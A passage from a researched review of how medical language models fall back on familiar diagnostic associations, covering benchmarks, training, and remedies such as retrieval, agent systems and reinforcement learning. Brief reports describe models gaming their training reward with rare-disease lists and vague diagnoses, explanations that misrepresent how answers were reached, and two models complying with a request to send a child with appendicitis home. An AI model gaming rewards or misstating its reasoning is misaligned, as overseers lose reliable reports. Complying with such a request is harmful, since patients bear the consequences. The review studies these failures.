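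Among the leading commercial models, the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored 78% and 68% on M-ARC, while GPT-4o scored 34%. The five physicians in the original study averaged 66%. M-ARC is the closest thing in the comparison to a test of shortcuts, so the two high scores are encouraging. But those two models differ from GPT-4o in much more than reasoning, and in the original study DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 beat its non-reasoning model V3 by only two points.

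The scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-72B, a medical model, scored 55.7% on M-ARC with a plain question and 30.3% when Merenda and colleagues asked it to reason step by step. A single M-ARC score is therefore a weak basis for ranking models.

The evidence suggests that reasoning helps models answer difficult medical questions but doesn't reliably stop them from following familiar associations. Allowing leading models to reason for longer also made almost no difference to their performance on images of rare anatomy.

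### Model size

Larger models usually do better on medical tasks. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks using real clinical text in nine languages, such as predicting diseases from hospital notes or extracting findings from them. Within a model family, accuracy mostly rose with size. Across generations, larger models sometimes scored lower. For example, Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, scored 35.1 out of 100, while the older Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, scored 39.9.

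The results on M-ARC are similar but less consistent. Qwen3 without reasoning scored 23.3% in its smallest version and 52.7% in its 32-billion-parameter version. Google's Gemma 3 scored 36.7% with 12 billion parameters but only 24.0% with 27 billion.

Developers rarely publish the size of commercial models, but price gives a rough indication. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on 300 patients from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. The cost per patient varied about fiftyfold, but the models' scores differed by less than 15%. GPT-5 Mini scored within 5% of the best model for about two cents per patient, while Claude Opus 4.1, which had the highest price per token, scored lowest.

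Studies that test shortcuts more directly have found mixed results on whether more capable models rely on them less. In MedEinst, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the models most likely to repeat their first diagnosis. In MamaBench, the stronger models failed fewer of the changed cases, though the two studies counted failures differently. In the Mount Sinai study of misleading details, the frontier models did better than the others almost only in the 21 case families that clinicians also answered. None of these studies was designed to compare different sizes of the same model, so they show at most how shortcut errors vary with general ability.

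The comparisons also leave out the leading models of late 2026. Guo, Du and colleagues published *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* in September 2026, but they had tested GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and April.

### Medical training and clinical tools

Training on medical text changes which associations a model learns. Training on clinical notes, for example, enabled MeLLaMA to recognize many hospital abbreviations that its parent model didn't. But more medical text also brings more descriptions of classic cases, so a medically trained model won't necessarily learn when to override an association.

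In BRIDGE, most medical models did no better than comparable general ones:

| Medical model | Score | General model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 40.8 | Gemma-3-27B | 39.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | 41.0 | Qwen2.5-72B | 41.6 |
| Llama-3-70B-UltraMedical | 33.4 | Llama-3.1-70B | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 20.2 | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.0 |

The third comparison is unfair to the medical model, because its developers started from an older version of Llama. The fourth doesn't have this problem. Still, some of the medical models' errors seem to come from difficulty following instructions. After seeing five worked examples of a task, the medical model Meditron-70B improved from 15.7 to 32.1, and Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B from 14.2 to 33.1. Five examples can't teach much medicine, so they probably helped by showing the models what kind of answer to give.

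BRIDGE does not test shortcuts. On M-ARC, medically trained models seem to do somewhat better than the general models they are based on. MedGemma beat Gemma 3 by 16 percentage points at the smaller of two sizes and by 12 at the larger. A medical version of Microsoft's Phi-4 beat the original by about 10 points, but a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 6 points lower than the original.

Two medical models built on Qwen2.5-72B had almost opposite strengths. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, which was also trained to reason, correctly answered 46.0% of the hard MedQA questions and 37.0% of M-ARC. Aloe-Beta-72B scored 16.3% and 55.7%. The contrast may not be stable, because Aloe's M-ARC score fell sharply under a different prompt. But it suggests that a medical model can do well on hard exam questions without being good at resisting familiar answers.

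Doctors are more likely to use a finished product than one of these models. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are assistants for clinicians that rely heavily on passages from medical references. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared both assistants with three general models on 500 MedQA questions and 500 prompts from HealthBench, an OpenAI test that scores health advice against physicians' criteria.

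| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

On MedQA, neither clinical tool was significantly worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tools were much further behind on HealthBench, but GPT-4.1 marked the answers, and it might be biased towards the style of GPT-5, which is also an OpenAI model. That bias can't easily explain why Gemini and Claude also scored so much higher than the clinical tools. The tools scored lower mainly on completeness, communication and awareness of context, which matter to users but have little to do with shortcut associations.

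The companies have not disclosed how their tools work, so the comparison can't show whether the underlying models, the retrieved passages or the style of the answers caused the lower scores. The scores are still a reason not to assume that a product for doctors is more accurate than a general chatbot. Neither test includes matched typical and atypical cases, so how much the tools rely on shortcuts is unknown.

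### Knowledge that models fail to apply

Researchers also disagree about whether even strong models reason about a case or merely match patterns. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, argue that models often have the relevant knowledge but can't use it reliably. They gave six models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, short clinical descriptions, each followed by a statement, and asked whether the statement followed from the description, contradicted it or did neither. They used separate true-or-false questions to check whether the models knew the medical facts involved.

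The models got 91.8% of the knowledge questions right but only 25% of the main questions. One description was of a 40-year-old woman with a mild fever and pain near a kidney, but no cough. A model accepted the statement that pneumonia was "ruled out", because her symptoms made it unlikely. When asked directly, it agreed that pneumonia remained possible and could be serious. This is a small example of the early narrowing that Rao and colleagues describe, and the model evidently had the knowledge to avoid it.

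The size of the gap is less convincing. The models scored below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, and they usually repeated the same answer when asked again. Such consistent errors can come from a shortcut, but they can also occur if the models used the labels in a different sense from the researchers.

Some of the labels are doubtful. One group of questions pairs results from a trial without a comparison group with the statement that the drug works. The paper's template labels this a contradiction, but its analysis treats "neither" as the correct answer. "Neither" is right by the paper's definitions, since such a trial can't show that a drug doesn't work.

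Another description is of a woman with severe kidney disease taking a dangerous dose of the diabetes drug metformin. The statement is that the treatment should control her blood sugar, lower her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. The expected answer is "contradiction", but a drug can be unsafe for a patient and still lower her blood sugar. Models averaged 4% on this group of questions. One response that chose "neither" did not mention the danger, a serious omission whichever label is correct.

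The knowledge questions also gave the models a large hint. Asking whether metformin is dangerous in severe kidney disease tells the model which risk to consider, whereas the main question requires the model to identify that risk itself. This difference matters because patients' cases don't come with the decisive fact pointed out. But the study had only ten examples in each of four groups, and some labels are in doubt, so it is better evidence that this failure occurs than of how often it does.

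Guo and colleagues found a similar gap on a Chinese qualifying exam in prenatal ultrasound. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all 16 matching questions right, but only 12 of the 20 questions based on a clinical vignette. A senior physician got 19 of those 20 right. But a less experienced physician got 13, and the models scored 89% to 96% on linked questions that followed a developing case, so the models' difficulty with vignettes may be specific to these 20 questions.

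### What a written rationale can show

Bassett and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They had ten models each give a diagnosis and the clinical reasoning behind it for 300 Johannesburg patients. Scoring the answers required more than 10,000 ratings, too many for the doctors, so a jury of three language models rated each diagnosis and its reasoning separately from 1 to 5. The two ratings were closely related (a rank correlation of 0.85) and never differed by three points or more. According to the paper, this "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis".

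A strong correlation between ratings of a model's diagnoses and ratings of its stated reasons doesn't show that the reasons played a part in choosing the diagnosis. A program could produce the same correlation by picking a disease from one striking symptom and then copying the textbook's reasons for diagnosing that disease. Its reasons would resemble an expert's when the diagnosis was right and support the wrong disease when it was wrong, so both ratings would be high or low together.

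The scoring method could strengthen the correlation further, because the same jury rated both the diagnosis and the reasoning, and its opinion of the first could influence its rating of the second. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the jury saw the expert panel's reasoning. According to its methods section, the jury did not, but its scoring guide defines good reasoning as reasoning that matches the panel's. Without the panel's reasoning, the jury would have had to judge largely by whether the diagnosis was right.

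In one of the paper's examples, a human panel gave a model's reasoning 5 out of 5 even though it didn't use the decisive finding. A patient had sudden weakness on the right side and trouble speaking, which could mean either a blocked artery in the brain or a bleed. The panel diagnosed a blockage because a CT scan showed no bleeding. The model gave the same diagnosis, but wrote only that the CT images "would help rule out" a bleed, without stating what they showed.

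The correlation is evidence against one simple possibility, that models guess well and then add generic text unrelated to the case. The diagnoses are better evidence of ability. Working from real records with laboratory results, scans and radiologists' reports, all ten models scored higher on average than the diagnoses doctors had recorded on the wards. A system that only matched one symptom to one disease would be unlikely to score that well. However, these records contained far more information than a doctor has when a patient first arrives, and all ten models scored lower on their differentials than on their diagnoses, in line with the results of Rao and colleagues.

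Models can also write convincing reasoning about things they have no knowledge of. Those tested on the Glianorex, an invented organ, made up reasons for their answers. Jullien and colleagues cite earlier work showing that step-by-step explanations can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, even when the answer is correct. Reasoning can influence an answer only if the model writes it before answering. Even then, the model may settle on a diagnosis early and use the rest of its reasoning to support it, as GPT-5 seemed to do in some MedEinst cases when it explained away the decisive finding.

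A stronger test would change the case or the model's reasoning. For the stroke patient, researchers could change the CT result to show a bleed and check whether the diagnosis changes along with the explanation. They could also edit the model's reasoning before it answers, for example by replacing "no bleeding" with "bleeding", and see whether the diagnosis changes too. If the diagnosis stays the same after this edit, the written reasoning did not determine the answer.

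## Which changes to prompts, retrieval and training reduce the errors?

Since more capable models still make shortcut errors, researchers have tried changing the prompt, the documents given to the model, the procedure it follows and its training. Several of these changes raise accuracy on counterfactual pairs. They usually raise it on the original cases too, so it is hard to tell whether a model has become less likely to keep its first diagnosis or just better at diagnosis.

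### Warnings and examples in the prompt

In *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models*, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) introduced BiasMedQA, an early test of prompts. They added one sentence in favour of a wrong answer to each of 1,273 MedQA questions. To test frequency bias, they wrote that doctors usually give that diagnosis in such cases. In other versions, they wrote that colleagues or the patient favoured the wrong answer, or that a similar patient seen recently had that diagnosis.

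The three remedies tested were a short warning about the bias, an example of a wrong answer caused by it, and that example together with a correct one. GPT-4 answered 72.7% of the questions correctly with no added sentence, 62.7% with a sentence that introduced frequency bias, and 72.0% when a warning was added as well. Under recency bias, one example of a wrong answer raised its accuracy from 67.9% to 74.2%. This is higher than the 72.7% it scored without any bias, so the example may also have helped with the questions in general. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B gained little from warnings.

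These results are mostly of historical interest because the models date from 2023. The test was also easier than correcting shortcut associations, which are learned in training and don't come from a misleading sentence in the prompt. In the test, the misleading idea was in a sentence of the prompt that the model could learn to discount, and each warning named the bias that the researchers had just introduced.

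Newer prompts give more general advice. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, studied premature closure, which means settling on an answer before there is enough information. They removed the correct option from half of a set of 500 MedQA questions and told five models that they could decline to choose. A second prompt encouraged the models more strongly to abstain when uncertain. These are the shares of unanswerable questions on which the models chose an option anyway:

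| Model | Ordinary prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |

Most of the models lost little accuracy on the questions that still had a correct option. Excluding Grok 3, the average drop was one percentage point across this test and a similar one with African exam questions. Grok 3 improved most on the unanswerable questions but also lost more accuracy on the answerable ones, so it may simply have become more reluctant to answer.

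Declining to choose from a bad list of options is partly a test-taking skill, as with the "None of the other answers" questions. In free-text answers to 861 health questions, the safety prompt reduced premature closure by only 4 to 8 percentage points. It also failed in some dangerous cases, including a request that described a five-year-old with classic signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied under both prompts, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis.

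### Longer reasoning and voting

Asking a model to think more, without telling it what to look for, seems to do little to correct a strong first impression. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models conversations between a triage nurse and a patient, and asked at five points how urgent the case was. The models' ratings depended mainly on the first four turns, which contain the patient's main complaint. Deleting later turns, which contain vital signs and medical history, barely changed the models' accuracy.

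The researchers tried switching on the models' reasoning mode, asking for a plan before the answer, and taking a majority vote over five answers. The two smallest models improved slightly with one of these methods. The other four, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, did worse with each of the three than with a plain prompt.

Taking a majority vote over several attempts removes random errors, but not the systematic errors caused by an association that all the attempts share. If an association leads a model to the same wrong answer in 70% of its attempts, the majority answer from five attempts will be wrong about 84% of the time.

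Most of the conversations were simulated, and the task was to judge urgency, not to name a disease. But the conversations do seem to have contained enough information for a better answer. On 50 of the simulated ones, three emergency clinicians scored at least 0.887 for agreement with the correct ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best model scored 0.295 on the same conversations when it could choose when to answer.

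Explicitly asking for more than one diagnosis may not work either. *CLIMB* (2026) tests models on patients who have two diseases. The prompt included an instruction not to stop at one diagnosis, but when both diseases were equally severe, GPT-5.6 diagnosed the one whose findings came first in the consultation about twice as often as the other.

The base-rate instruction in the Mount Sinai study worked much better, but it nearly described the error being tested. Prompts seem to help most when they name the particular error, and a user with a real patient doesn't know which error to name. A more promising general instruction would be to look for evidence against the first diagnosis. None of these studies tested this instruction alone, although it is a step in several of the larger systems described below.

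### Why ordinary retrieval misses the change

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model passages from reference documents before it answers. This could correct a shortcut if a passage explained what the decisive finding means. The usual way to choose passages is to convert every text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then fetch the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the patient's case.

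The two cases in a counterfactual pair share almost all their words, so their embeddings are nearly the same. In MamaBench, the typical similarity is about 0.94, where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. Adewuyi and colleagues point out that the system will therefore fetch nearly the same passages for both cases. If it fetches passages about collapsed lungs for a young man with chest pain, it may still fetch nothing about clots when his history changes from a collapsed lung to a thrombosis.

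This doesn't necessarily lead to the same diagnosis, because the model still reads the changed case, and a good passage may cover both diseases. Adewuyi and colleagues conclude that ordinary retrieval does not help, but they compare GPT-4o using retrieval to other models without it. They report no result for GPT-4o without retrieval, so their data can't show whether retrieval helps.

### Evidence-anchored retrieval

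Their alternative, evidence-anchored retrieval, searches for each important finding separately. It has three stages:

1. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, extracts the important facts from the case, such as the patient's age, main problem, signs of severity and risk factors.
2. The system fetches five passages in the usual way and checks whether they cover each fact. For any fact they don't cover, it asks how that fact changes the management of the patient's condition, and fetches more passages. The model receives at most eight.
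3. The model gets instructions to form a diagnosis from the case before consulting the passages, to overrule the passages if necessary, and to check that the diagnosis accounts for all the key findings.

The coverage of a fact e is its similarity to the closest passage c among those already fetched:

coverage(e) = max over c of cos(e, c)

A fact with coverage below 0.6 counts as a gap. For the man with chest pain, "past deep vein thrombosis" should have low coverage in passages about collapsed lungs. The second search would then target the thrombosis directly and be much more likely to find passages on pulmonary embolism.

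Adewuyi and colleagues added the parts one at a time with GPT-4o. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 217, with each result:

| Version | Both cases right | Only original right | Only changed case right | Neither right | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five passages | 94 | 61 | 36 | 26 | 39.4% |
| With coverage check only | 94 | 61 | 37 | 25 | 39.4% |
| With instructions only | 101 | 62 | 35 | 19 | 38.0% |
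| All three stages | 107 | 60 | 32 | 18 | 35.9% |

The coverage check alone could hardly have helped, because it found the gaps but did not fill them. With all three stages, the trap rate fell by 3.5 percentage points, but the number of pairs in which GPT-4o solved only the original case barely changed, from 61 to 60. The rate fell mainly because the model solved more of the originals, 167 instead of 155. It also solved more of the changed cases, 139 instead of 130. The method therefore made GPT-4o somewhat better at both kinds of case, with no sign that it helped more where a finding had changed.

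The result looks better against another baseline, in which GPT-4o received only two passages. That version solved 168 original cases and then failed about 67 of the changed ones, compared with 60 for the full method. It was also more accurate than the five-passage version, which suggests that some of the full method's gain over the five-passage version came from undoing harm caused by the extra passages.

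Claude Sonnet 4.6's trap rate fell from 25.8% (46 failures among 178 solved originals) to 20.3% (36 among 177). This difference of ten pairs could be due to chance. The baseline was Claude without retrieval, so the improvement might also come from having any reference documents or from the reasoning instructions. Adewuyi and colleagues wrote those instructions after analysing 113 failures and don't mention drawing these from a separate set of cases, so the instructions may be partly fitted to the test cases.

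The method requires only an extra model call, a few more searches and a longer prompt. Accuracy on Claude's original cases hardly changed (82.0% before, 81.6% after). The method looks worth testing on a larger set of pairs, with ordinary retrieval and the instructions alone as controls.

### ECR-Agent

Chen and colleagues, who built MedEinst, tried to change the model's reasoning procedure. Their system, ECR-Agent, uses the open model Qwen3-32B and starts with two separate pathways. In the intuitive pathway, the model lists five likely diagnoses. In the analytic one, it summarises the case without reference to any diagnosis and marks each observation as present, absent or not mentioned. Keeping these separate should make the model record a decisive finding even if its first diagnosis makes that finding seem unimportant.

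The system next draws a graph that connects the patient's findings to the candidate diseases. It searches medical databases for typical features of each disease and for features that separate one candidate from another. A model then labels the connections, for example as a match or a conflict. Finally, the system works out which findings the patient should have if each disease were the right one. If an expected finding isn't in the case, even after a second reading, the system adds a "shadow node" that counts against that disease.

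Each disease d gets a score:

S(d) = w₁ × matches − w₂ × conflicts − w₃ × shadow nodes

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of evidence counts. The model bases its final choice on the scores, its first impression and similar cases stored in a memory.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the man with chest pain and a past thrombosis. Pulmonary embolism has four matches, including the thrombosis. Spontaneous pneumothorax has two matches, one shadow node because the case mentions no imaging, and one finding that supposedly rules it out. If every weight is 1 and that finding counts as a conflict, embolism scores 4 and pneumothorax scores 0.

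The answer is the intended one, but some of the evidence is wrong. A past thrombosis makes embolism more likely without ruling out pneumothorax. Both diagnoses need imaging to confirm them, yet only pneumothorax loses a point for the lack of it. Sudden breathlessness is counted twice among the four matches for embolism, much as the co-occurrence ranker counted one girl's body hair three times. One match for pneumothorax includes the man's earlier pneumothorax, which was removed from the changed case. Counting connections also ignores how strong each piece of evidence is.

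### How much did ECR-Agent help?

On MedEinst, the trap rate was 43.46% for Qwen3-32B alone, 38.32% with the reasoning procedure and 33.75% after Chen and colleagues added the memory. Converting the published percentages into approximate numbers of pairs gives a more complicated picture:

| | Qwen3-32B alone | With reasoning procedure | With memory as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case solved | 2,167 | 2,987 | 3,741 |
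| Both cases solved | 638 | 1,073 | 1,303 |
| First diagnosis repeated | 942 | 1,145 | 1,262 |
| Another wrong answer to the changed case | 587 | 769 | 1,176 |
| Trap rate | 43.5% | 38.3% | 33.8% |
| Any wrong second answer, as share of solved originals | 71% | 64% | 65% |

The number of pairs in which the system solved both cases doubled, to 24.2% of all pairs, compared with 15.8% for GPT-5. This is a real improvement, but the number in which it repeated the first diagnosis also rose, by about a third, because it solved many more of the original cases. The memory reduced the trap rate mostly by replacing repeated diagnoses with other wrong ones. It brought no improvement under the wider rule, which counts any wrong answer to a changed case.

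The memory also gave ECR-Agent an advantage over the other models. Chen and colleagues filled it by running the system on 853 training cases, with GPT-5 giving feedback for up to three rounds when a diagnosis was wrong. The training cases came from DDXPlus, the same computer-generated collection as the test cases, and covered the same 49 diseases in much the same phrasing. No patient appears in both sets, but the stored cases show how DDXPlus links findings to diseases. They may also include changed cases, since Chen and colleagues drew them from a support set of pairs made the same way as the test pairs.

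The memory accounts for 14 of the 29 percentage points that ECR-Agent gained on the original cases and for nearly half of the drop in the trap rate. Familiarity with DDXPlus could explain much of the memory's contribution. Giving plain Qwen3-32B the same 853 cases as examples would show how much the graph adds, and running ECR-Agent on MamaBench would show whether its gains carry over to cases written by clinicians.

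Elaborate procedures don't necessarily help. MDAgent, in which several copies of a model take different roles and debate, lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the original cases from 40.3% to 29.7%. Chen and colleagues argue that the copies share misleading associations and reinforce them, a weakness that voting also has.

### The penalty for missing findings

ECR-Agent's shadow nodes could harm the patients who most need protection from shortcuts. If a woman is having a heart attack without chest pain, the system will check for the findings expected in a heart attack, including chest pain, and count the absence of chest pain against the correct diagnosis.

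Some penalty is right, but ECR-Agent's formula gives every shadow node the same weight. The size of the penalty should depend on how often the finding is absent in the disease and in the alternatives. In the earlier illustration, chest pain was absent in 33% of heart attacks and 80% of the other conditions, so its absence should divide the odds of a heart attack by about 2.4. If only 5% of patients with another disease lacked a certain symptom, compared with 80% of patients with the alternatives, its absence should divide the odds by 16. Because the formula adds points, each penalty should be proportional to the logarithm of these factors, which makes the second about three times the first.

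The system can also penalise a disease because a case doesn't mention a finding, as it did with the imaging, and short emergency department notes leave out a lot. MedEinst can't reveal this problem because its patients mostly have typical features of one disease or the other. The 25 atypical vignettes that Shikino and colleagues used would be a better test.

### Editing the case during diagnosis

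*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, in which models create counterfactual cases while working on a diagnosis. One model chooses several medical specialists for a case, and copies of the model play them. Each specialist removes or changes a finding and measures how much this alters the model's confidence in a diagnosis. A large change suggests that the diagnosis depends on that finding. The specialists discuss the results for several rounds, and a judge makes the final decision.

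You et al. tested the system with seven models on two collections of hospital cases and one of published case reports. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 39.0% accuracy with the system, 13.2 percentage points higher than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but a small medical model called m1 gained only 2.2 points. DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.1 points higher with the system than with the next-best method. On one of the hospital collections, though, the small model MedGemma got 22.5% of the cases right with the system and 26.7% with a few worked examples, which showed the model how general the expected diagnoses were.

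None of these collections consists of counterfactual pairs, so the gains show better diagnosis but not necessarily less reliance on shortcuts. The method is also limited because it measures what the model responds to, not what matters medically. If a model ignores the man's thrombosis, deleting it will barely change the model's confidence, and the specialists may conclude that the thrombosis is unimportant. The test would work better on a finding that the model relies on too much. If removing the family history of pneumothorax made the model's confidence fall sharply, the specialists would have a good reason to question the diagnosis. The method also needs many model calls, since several specialists edit and reconsider the case over several rounds.

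### Taking the calculation out of the model

*MoBayes* uses a separate program, not the language model, to make the diagnosis. The language model turns the patient's answers into findings, each with a level of certainty, and words the next question. The program applies Bayes' rule, using a table of how common each disease is and how often each finding occurs in it. It selects the next finding to ask about by which should most reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis, and gives a diagnosis when one disease becomes probable enough.

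This addresses the problem of a fixed penalty. If the table shows that a third of heart attacks occur without chest pain, the program will lower the probability of a heart attack by the right amount when a patient has no chest pain. Staff can also inspect the table and correct it for their own hospital without retraining a model.

On 50 simulated patients from DDXPlus, the system ranked the correct disease first for 39, using the cheap model GPT-5.4-nano for the conversation. GPT-5.4 working alone did so for 30. The results by how common the diseases are come from small groups:

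| Diseases | Patients | *MoBayes* correct | GPT-5.4 alone correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common third | 20 | 18 | 11 |
| Middle third | 17 | 12 | 12 |
| Rarest third | 13 | 9 | 7 |

The largest gain was for common diseases, so correcting a bias against rare ones can't explain most of the advantage. The program learned its table from about a million DDXPlus training records, while GPT-5.4 had to rely on general medical knowledge. As with ECR-Agent's memory, this training data favours the system on a test from the same source.

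A fairer comparison used a table that GPT-5.4 itself had written. The score combined how often a system gave a diagnosis with how often those diagnoses were right. Separating out the calculation helped with rare diseases, where *MoBayes* scored 84 and GPT-5.4 alone scored 75, but did some harm with common ones, where *MoBayes* scored 83 and GPT-5.4 alone scored 95. The separation also can't remove an association that is already in the table. If the model that writes the table overestimates how often heart attacks cause chest pain, the program will apply that mistake consistently.

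The language model can still introduce errors. Among 83 wrong diagnoses by six versions of the system, 41 involved several reports of findings that the patient's record did not contain. Some of these reports came from the model that played the patient. The program also covers only the diseases in its table, and it assumes that findings are independent once the disease is known. These limits are serious for general use but less so in a clinic that deals with a short list of well-studied conditions.

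### Fine-tuning on rules and exceptions

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples chosen for a particular purpose. It could weaken a shortcut in the model itself, but the most closely related studies had other aims.

Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2026), in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Llama 3 8B on 15,000 worked examples of guidelines applied to intensive-care records. One of the guidelines, SOFA, rates the failure of six organ systems and adds up the points. Some examples contained exceptions, in which a chronic illness or a treatment changed the score for an organ. In the test with exceptions, the trained model calculated the current total correctly for 97.9% of patients. The best model without this training, which had the rules and a single example in its prompt, did so for 40.7%.

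The trained model also applied artificial exceptions correctly when the diagnosis codes that triggered them were new but belonged to familiar groups. So a fairly small model can learn that a particular fact overrides the usual rule. However, the study did not test shortcut associations. Each of its exceptions had a definite trigger and result, whereas nothing in the record of a woman with a painless heart attack marks her as an exception. When the model had to forecast the next day's measurements before applying the rules, it got the total right only about 20% of the time.

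### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. *MedUPS* (Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to uncommon cases. The researchers divided 5,535 published case reports into steps and trained models to predict what came next, such as a test, a treatment or a suspected diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 55.2% to 66.7% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 47.2% to 57.8% for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

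Uncommon cases are more relevant to shortcut errors than exam questions are, and learning to order the right medical test could prevent some of these errors. But the training did not use the final diagnoses, and the evaluation included no matched typical cases. DeepSeek's model supplied both the training rewards and the final marks, though with different instructions, so the trained models may have partly learned to produce answers that DeepSeek's model scores highly. No clinicians helped build the data.

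*MedAction* (2026) comes nearer to rewarding a model for revising its diagnosis correctly. It gives credit for a useful test only if the model's leading diagnosis does not then move further from the correct one on a map of related diseases. With this reward, the diagnosis moved further away after 4.6% of tests, compared with 15.2% when the model was rewarded for ordering the same tests as the original doctors. Some improvement was to be expected, because the reward and the measure are nearly the same. Testing on counterfactual pairs would be a more independent check.

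No one seems to have published results from training a model on counterfactual pairs of diagnoses and testing it on pairs from another source. *RareDxR1* (2026) notes a similar gap for rare diseases, since most medical reinforcement learning has dealt with general question answering. Chen and colleagues made 10,689 further pairs from the DDXPlus training cases for purposes such as fine-tuning, so the training material exists.

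Training on such pairs alone could teach a model a new shortcut. In every MedEinst pair, the finding that doesn't fit the rest of the story decides the diagnosis. A model could learn to follow whichever detail looks out of place, and would then do worse on a case like the traveller with a cough, where the trip to Nigeria is a distraction according to the answer key. A better training set would also include pairs in which the changed detail should make little difference.

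### Atypical disease and false alarms

Any change that makes a model more likely to flag atypical cases of a disease will also make it flag more people who don't have the disease. In the illustrative group of 10,000 patients, 7,765 had no chest pain, and 165 of those were having a heart attack. Suppose a new prompt leads a model to flag 60% of these heart attacks, but also 10% of the other patients without pain. It would find 99 heart attacks and raise 760 false alarms, or nearly eight for each heart attack found. That trade-off is worthwhile if a flag leads to an ECG, but not if it leads to an invasive test.

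In several of the experiments, changes that improved answers on unusual cases worsened them on more typical cases. Telling GPT-5 to expect unusual anatomy greatly improved its answers on atypical images but nearly halved its accuracy on typical ones. *MoBayes* tested its program once with the disease frequencies from DDXPlus and once with all diseases equally likely at the start. Ignoring the frequencies raised the number of correct diagnoses from 8 to 10 among the 13 patients with the rarest diseases, but lowered it from 13 to 11 among the 17 in the middle group. The total stayed at 35 of 50. These differences of two patients could be chance, but they are in the direction that Bayes' rule predicts.

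Training can overcorrect these errors. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that learned to add rare diseases to every case because this sometimes earned a reward. Others gave diagnoses so vague that they matched many diseases. The researchers then penalized answers that contradicted the facts of the case or fitted most of the diseases that the patient's original doctors had considered and rejected.

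A trap rate can't detect this kind of overcorrection, because it covers only cases in which the diagnosis should change. A system that abandoned its first diagnosis at every unusual detail could score very well. To measure overcorrection, researchers would have to test the same remedy on case pairs in which the added detail is irrelevant and on ordinary patients in realistic proportions, and count the unnecessary tests the system recommends.

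## Can a model tell when its first association is likely to be wrong?

None of the tested remedies removes shortcut errors completely, so it would help if a model could at least flag the answers it is likely to get wrong. Without a warning, wrong suggestions can mislead doctors. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) cites a randomized trial in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower when a language model gave them wrong suggestions. These physicians had taken AI-literacy training and could choose whether to consult the model.

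Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking it for a percentage, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. A shortcut association can make both measures misleadingly high. The repeated answers can all rely on the same association, as they can in majority voting. The association can also affect the stated percentage, because the same model produces it from the same case.

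Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-8B, answer each exam question eight times. On MedQA, all eight answers agreed for 59% of the questions, and 100 of those 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder test, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Eight random picks from four options would all agree only about once in 16,000 questions, so these errors are systematic. Wang and colleagues attribute them to misconceptions from the training data, but they did not examine the causes, and some of the errors may be gaps in knowledge. Agreement is still informative on average. When the system needed four rounds of discussion to agree on a MedQA answer, it was wrong 58.2% of the time.

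### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A common summary is the calibration error, which groups answers of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

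Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidenceᵢ − outcomeᵢ)²

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 cases right and assigns 90% confidence to every answer. Its Brier score is 0.60 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.40 × (0.9 − 0)², or 0.33. A lower score is better, and assigning 50% to every answer would score 0.25. The table compares this model with two others that also get 60 cases right. The last column shows the AUC, which is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half.

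| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every case | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% for every case | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 50 cases (45 right), 30% for the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

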